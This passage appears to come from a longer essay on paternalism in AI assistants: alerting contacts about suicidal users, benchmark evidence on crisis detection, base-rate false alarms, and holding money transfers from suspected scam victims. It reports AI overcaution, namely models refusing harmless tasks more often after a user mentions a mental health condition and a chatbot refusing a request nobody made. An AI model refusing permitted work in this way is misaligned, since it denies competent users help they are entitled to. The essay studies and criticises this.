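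The chatbot urged her to seek professional help, make a safety plan and write down people to contact, and it gave her the number of the American crisis line, 988. Her mother, Laura Reiley, thinks a page of bullet points was easy to ignore. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, says a human therapist would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, and that the chatbot should have explored why Reiley's daughter didn't want to tell her therapist or anybody else. It could also have helped her find a way to tell them. Even Mill allows this kind of persuasion, so an assistant can do much more than this one did before the question of alerting someone comes up.

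The argument for an alert is that the people best able to help Reiley's daughter did not know she needed help. Scripps News' *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final conversation happens with a machine* quotes the lawyer Dan Gerl as saying that licensed therapists have a legal duty to act when a patient talks about hurting themselves, and that AI platforms are not licensed professionals. In NPR's account, Reiley says that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would probably have reached real people, and her daughter might still be alive.

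The argument against telling someone is that people may confide in a chatbot precisely because it won't tell anyone. Rottenberg had told the chatbot to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals, according to Scripps News, although it did suggest professional help, according to the log that NPR describes. In an essay that Futurism quotes, Reiley wrote that a human therapist might have had her daughter committed to hospital, and that fear of this may be why her daughter kept her darkest thoughts from the therapist she had. If chatbots alerted someone too, some people might confide in nobody. Reiley told Scripps News in 2025 that she can't know whether her daughter would otherwise have confided in a person.

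An assistant also talks to far more people than any therapist does. NPR calculates from OpenAI's figures that more than 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in their conversations with ChatGPT. Even if an assistant could detect distress fairly reliably, alerts on that scale would expose many people who were in no immediate danger, some of them to relatives who are contributing to their distress.

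Letting the user choose the contact avoids much of this. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name one other adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to reach out first. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, and the company aims to finish the review in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, without details or transcripts of the chat. The user can change or remove the contact at any time.

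This is a fairly good form of prior authorisation. The user picks the person, knows roughly what that person will learn, and hears about the alert before it goes out. Chatterjee reports that when Whiteside ran focus groups with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts, participants wanted to set up such a contact "while they were thinking clearly". The right to remove the contact at any time protects the user's freedom, but it also lets someone in a crisis switch the protection off immediately. A short delay on removal, like the one on cancelling scam blocking, might suit people who ask for it.

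The feature does nothing for people who never turn it on. Neither Chatterjee nor her editor had seen ChatGPT mention it, and a colleague who opened a new account got no prompt either. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told her that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, which may make them reluctant to name anyone. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a user can open another account, and that being turned down by the person they choose may add to their distress. Someone who has told a chatbot to keep everything private seems especially unlikely to sign up.

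If a user is suicidal, the question is whether an assistant may tell someone else without the user's permission. Feinberg would let others briefly hold a suicidal person back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument, that we would all agree to such short interventions because we know that any of us may become depressed. Nobody can physically restrain a person who is only typing, and bringing in another person may be the closest equivalent.

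That human being need not be a relative. Wilcox suggested to NPR that someone trained in suicide prevention might join the conversation and ask what is going on. This seems a better first step than alerting the family, because it reveals less to the people the user has to live with and begins with questions, as Feinberg's inquiry does. Companies should tell users about it before users start to confide, even though some will then say less. Alerting a relative without consent would be justified, if at all, only when death seems close and the user won't speak to anyone else. Even then, the case for a general policy depends on how many people it would stop from confiding.

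## Whether an assistant can judge if a choice is informed and free

Feinberg's soft paternalism lets others stop a choice that isn't voluntary enough, so it depends on how well they can judge whether it is, often in a hurry and with little evidence. Mill's passer-by could at least see whether the man was staggering, but an assistant often has only the words a user types.

### How people decide when to step in

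In *Knowledge and Freedom*, the economist Grossmann (2024) based two experiments with students on Mill's bridge. A chooser picks between a sure sum of money and a lottery that pays slightly more on average but has a 20 per cent chance of paying nothing. An intervener, who knows the odds, can leave the choice alone or impose one of the options. Interveners earn the same whatever the chooser gets, so they have no financial reason to intervene.

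In the first experiment, 300 interveners made decisions for choosers with nine different levels of knowledge: some would know nothing about the odds, some would see up to 1,000 draws from the lottery, and some would learn the exact odds. The more the chooser knew, the less often people intervened. In the second experiment, with 600 interveners, 22.0 per cent intervened when the chooser knew nothing and 7.7 per cent when the chooser knew everything. So most people seem to care whether a choice is informed, though most didn't intervene even when the chooser knew nothing.

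When Grossmann told the interveners that a chooser was equally likely to know everything or nothing, they intervened 31.3 per cent of the time. One would expect a figure about halfway between the other two rates, near 15 per cent, and Grossmann can only speculate about why it was higher. An assistant is nearly always unsure what its user knows. If the people who write its rules react as these students did, it will interfere most often when it has this uncertainty.

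Interveners could also tell one of the choosers the odds, and about four in five did. Roughly half of the interveners could also impose an option on this chooser. In that group, 6.4 per cent of those who shared the odds imposed an option, compared with 24.1 per cent of those who didn't. The comparison was exploratory, and only 28 people imposed an option. Still, someone who withholds the facts and then steps in is relying on ignorance they could have removed. Grossmann estimates that about 3 per cent of participants did this. An assistant that holds a payment should therefore always tell the user what it knows.

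Interveners' own preferences still influenced their decisions when they had good information about the chooser. For another chooser, Grossmann told them which option that person would have picked with full information. This affected which option they imposed, but Grossmann found no significant difference between its effect and that of their own preference. Interveners also leaned towards safety. In 23 cases both the intervener and the chooser preferred the lottery, and in 11 of them the intervener imposed the sure sum anyway. The numbers are small, but a similar leaning could lead an assistant's designers to treat keeping money in the bank as the right answer, even for the mechanic who needs to take a risk to buy her garage.

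*Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2026) found that making people wait before they choose, which seems gentler than overruling them, hardly changed the limits others set for them. In the study, 2,702 American adults made rules for someone playing a game with 25 boxes. Each box the player opens earns $20, but one wipes out all the winnings. The rule-makers could cap the number of boxes the player opened. They expected players who had a day to think to open about one box fewer than players who had to decide at once, yet they set almost the same cap for both, averaging 17.7 boxes with the delay and 17.4 without it.

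Of the rule-makers who could also impose the one-day wait themselves, 38.7 per cent did. They do not seem to have treated it as a substitute for a cap, since 64.5 per cent still capped the boxes, compared with 67.9 per cent of rule-makers who could not impose a wait. The share who restricted the player in some way rose to 78.0 per cent.

The player already knew the rules of the game, so the cap was hard paternalism in Feinberg's sense, and a day's reflection should have made the cap harder to defend. Grossmann warns that the game calls for calm calculation and that imposing both rules cost the rule-makers nothing, so people may behave differently over guns or medical procedures. Moving one's savings is more like the game than those decisions are. A company that lets its assistant hold payments overnight shouldn't assume that the assistant will then refuse fewer of them. It has to make the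 hold replace refusal, and require the assistant to send the money if the user passes the check.

### What models notice in a conversation

Much of the recent evidence on AI is about suicide and self-harm. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 English conversations in which clinicians had written the user's messages. The median model met 82.5 per cent of the clinicians' criteria for recognising the crisis, while the best met 93.3 per cent and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, met 20.2 per cent. In 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model met every recognition criterion, it still left out at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as pointing the user to a particular crisis service.

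Every user in that test was in distress, so it can't show how often a model would wrongly identify a crisis in someone who is merely gloomy. The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 75.1 per cent of judgments about whether a model had recognised the distress, partly because they differed on whether a reply must name it or can show awareness of it indirectly.

Models miss hints of risk more often than plain statements of it. *InvisibleBench* (2025) tested four models on 17 scenarios. On average, they detected 36.9 per cent of direct signals, such as a user saying they want to die, and 13.8 per cent of masked ones, such as a mention of stockpiling pills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 58.3 and 31.2 per cent. The test was small and the models are now old. But *Between Help and Harm* (2025), which used more than 2,000 messages, found that every model it tested handled indirect or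 ambiguous signs of risk poorly.

Researchers have also measured false alarms in detecting delusions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used a language model to flag messages whose writer seemed to believe something impossible or wildly implausible. The model caught 80 per cent of the user messages that most human raters considered delusional, but a third of the messages it flagged were not delusional by that standard. The raters often disagreed, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

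Some of these tests also cover danger from other people. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) provides 600 test examples that clinicians labelled for seven kinds of crisis, including domestic violence. The labels also cover timing, which matters because someone whose husband controlled her money last year may be free of him now.

None of these studies tests for drunkenness, and none quite measures whether a particular choice is informed and free, which is what a soft paternalist needs to know. A person's general state of mind is not enough to tell, because someone in despair can still make a sensible decision to pay the gas bill, and someone cheerful and lucid can be deceived into sending £40,000 to a fraudster.

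### Competent users turned away

A model can also be too cautious. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave models 176 harmless tasks to carry out with software tools, counterparts of the malicious tasks in a standard safety test. The models received the request alone, after a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading and films, or after the same biography with a final sentence added, "I have a mental health condition." The table gives the share of these tasks that three models refused.

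| Model | No biography | Biography | Biography and mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

The biography alone accounts for more than half of the rise for Opus. Yildirim reports that the effect of the extra sentence was usually modest and not always statistically reliable. Models also differed widely. Without a biography, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the harmless tasks. But an assistant can infer almost nothing from an unspecified mental health condition about whether a user can make a particular decision, so any increase in refusals because of it is a mistake.

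Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* reports very different results for the same three models. They refused at most 0.075 per cent of harmless requests, and Opus responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of requests that involved a clear risk. Those tests used single messages about suicide and self-harm, whereas Yildirim asked models to take actions. A model may be willing to discuss a subject and still refuse to act, and the savings case is about acting. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, though it gave undesirable answers to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

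*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) describes how such refusals feel. One person, who used ChatGPT partly as a spiritual guide, was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when the chatbot said it couldn't break curses. The user hadn't asked it to break one and said it should ask what people mean before refusing.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector of impaired choices will give mostly false alarms if such choices are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 conversations involve a seriously impaired choice, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of these (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99 per cent of the others (its specificity). It will flag 900 conversations that involve an impaired choice and 9,990 that do not, so only about 8 per cent of its flags will be right. The false alarms outnumber the correct flags because there are 999 conversations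 without an impaired choice for every conversation with one.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and estimates how often various signs of trouble appear among ChatGPT's users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) estimates that about one in 300 real conversations shows markers of severe vulnerability. The next table applies the same imaginary detector to these published rates.

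| Published rate | Cases per million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability, 1 in 300 conversations (*Who's in Charge?*) | 3,333 | 3,000 | 9,967 | 23% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% of weekly users (OpenAI) | 1,500 | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Possible psychosis or mania, 0.07% of weekly users (OpenAI) | 700 | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
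| Possible psychosis or mania, 0.01% of messages (OpenAI) | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 1% |

These rates measure vulnerability or symptoms, not impaired choices, and OpenAI says its estimates may change materially. But all of the rates are low enough to make most flags wrong.

When a condition is rare, a classifier can do well in testing and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a classifier built from 1,500 Reddit posts from forums associated with delusions and 1,500 from other forums, with a quarter of the posts kept for testing. It caught 88 per cent of the delusion-related test posts, and 94 per cent of its flags were correct. The paper's other scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the remaining test posts. If it performed equally well on a million users, of whom 0.07 per cent had the condition, it would correctly flag 616 users and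 wrongly flag nearly 20,000, so only about 3 per cent of its flags would be correct.

How an assistant may respond to a flag depends on how much a false alarm would burden the user. In the hypothetical example, a question that takes 30 seconds to answer would take the 9,990 unimpaired users about 83 hours in total. That seems reasonable for a chance to help 900 people. A 12-hour hold would delay the same users by nearly 120,000 hours in total, and some of them would miss a deadline. The threshold formula might still support holds if the possible loss were very large, but a question is so much less burdensome that the assistant should try it first. Blocking users based on the flag would wrong 11 people for every one it protected, and telling their relatives would be worse.

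The detector also misses 100 of the 1,000 impaired choices, so an assistant shouldn't warn only the users it has flagged. If a platform is on a fraud list, the assistant should tell everyone who tries to send money there.

### What an answer is worth

Asking users whether they are sure does little to show whether their choice is informed and free. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems that talk to people in a warm, humanlike way should respond to vulnerable situations rather than vulnerable groups, since the same person may be safe in one conversation and badly exposed in another. In one of the five kinds of situation in their framework, a person's power to decide is impaired, under pressure or at risk of passing to someone else. They conclude that apparent consent is not evidence of autonomy, because a coerced user may state a decision firmly, and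 a user who has slowly handed their judgment over to an AI system may be happy with the arrangement.

They also say that a system should treat the user's own account as "evidence rather than as symptom". An assistant that treats "I know what I'm doing" as a sign of manipulation would break this rule, and no user could ever satisfy such an assistant. The two claims are compatible if a firm statement counts as weak evidence, because people make such statements whether or not they are choosing freely.

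Hesitation is also weak evidence of whether a choice is informed and free. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026), a study of people whom scammers had targeted, quotes relatives who say that the target of a romance scam wouldn't believe any of them because the target's feelings were so strong. Another person had worked out that the story was probably a scam but still wondered what would happen if it wasn't. That person was tempted while thinking clearly. Many people also hesitate over good investments.

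Suppose, again with invented figures, that the assistant asks all 10,890 flagged users whether they are sure, and 85 per cent of the impaired users and 95 per cent of the others say yes. About 7.5 per cent of those who say yes are impaired, compared with 8.3 per cent of all flagged users. About 21 per cent of those who waver are impaired, so nearly four in five of them are choosing freely.

Now suppose the assistant asks something more specific, such as how the user found the platform and what would happen if they waited until tomorrow. If 80 per cent of the impaired users and 5 per cent of the others give a worrying answer, the assistant will still flag 720 impaired users and about 500 others, and the share of correct alarms will rise from 8 to 59 per cent. That could justify a short hold while somebody looks into it, but not a block, since about 500 people would lose control of their money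 because they answered a question badly. The improvement will be smaller if whatever caused the false flag, such as an unusual way of writing, also makes the answer look worrying.

A good question also lets the user explain something the assistant would not have guessed. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, a clinician discusses someone who asks for help getting methamphetamine. She would want to know what the person hoped to gain, because a landlord might have offered to waive the rent in exchange for the drug. That person would need help with housing and perhaps with the landlord, and an assistant that simply refused would not learn of either problem.

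Xu and colleagues add four limits on how a system uses what it learns. It should infer only what it needs to respond, let its assessment expire when the situation changes, allow the user to dispute it, and prefer reversible measures. They admit that their framework requires more than current systems reliably deliver. Its requirement never to treat agreement as authorisation is too strong for an assistant that handles money, because no user could then authorise a payment. A better rule is that agreement isn't enough on its own when there are other signs of pressure.

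### The drunk user and the hurried one

In (C), the user is drunk or manic. An assistant can't see or smell signs of drinking, and bad typing may come from dyslexia, a second language or a crowded bus. The best sign of drunkenness is often that the user mentions it. If they write that they have finished a bottle of wine and are finally going to make the transfer, the assistant has a specific reason to think the choice may be impaired. Such evidence can justify an overnight hold, which is a better test than a question because a drunk person may correctly say how much money would be left and not care. The user's style of writing alone wouldn't justify a hold, because relying on it would delay too many sober people.

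Mania is rarer and harder to recognise. The independent signs that Feinberg's view requires would have to appear in the conversation, as when a user says that they haven't slept for four nights and will own the platform by Friday, and can't say what they would live on if they lost the money. Even then the assistant could be wrong, because some people write like that about everything. It may hold the transfer while it asks more questions, but it shouldn't keep the money for weeks based only on its own reading of some messages. Someone qualified should talk to the user before the hold lasts that long. When the episode is over, the assistant should stop treating the user as manic.

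In (E), a caller is hurrying the user, and the assistant can learn more from the circumstances than from the user's tone. Suppose that 1,000 users are trying to send everything they have to a new payee while someone on the phone tells them that the offer is about to close, and that 300 of them are talking to a fraudster. The detector from the earlier example would flag 270 of these and only 7 of the others, so 97 per cent of its flags would be right. That figure is too optimistic, because an honest customer with a real deadline looks rather like a victim. But even if the detector wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the honest customers, about two-thirds of its flags would be right. This is an example of Feinberg's presumption.

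The assistant first has to find out about the caller, and the best way is to ask an open question. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that revises its assessment of a customer-service conversation with each new message. In a sample conversation, a customer confirms paying about $500 with gift cards, which on its own shows only that the payment was intentional. The customer then explains that "they" had insisted on gift cards as the only way to prevent an immediate power cut. A yes-or-no question about whether the payment was intentional would not have revealed this pressure.

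If the user says that nobody else is on the line, the assistant shouldn't rely on that answer, because a fraudster may have told them to say it. It can ask the user to hang up and ring the firm on the number in the regulator's register, and hold the transfer until they have done so. The user will still be able to invest with an honest firm after the call. Once the user has checked the firm and can explain the investment in their own words, the assistant should send the money.
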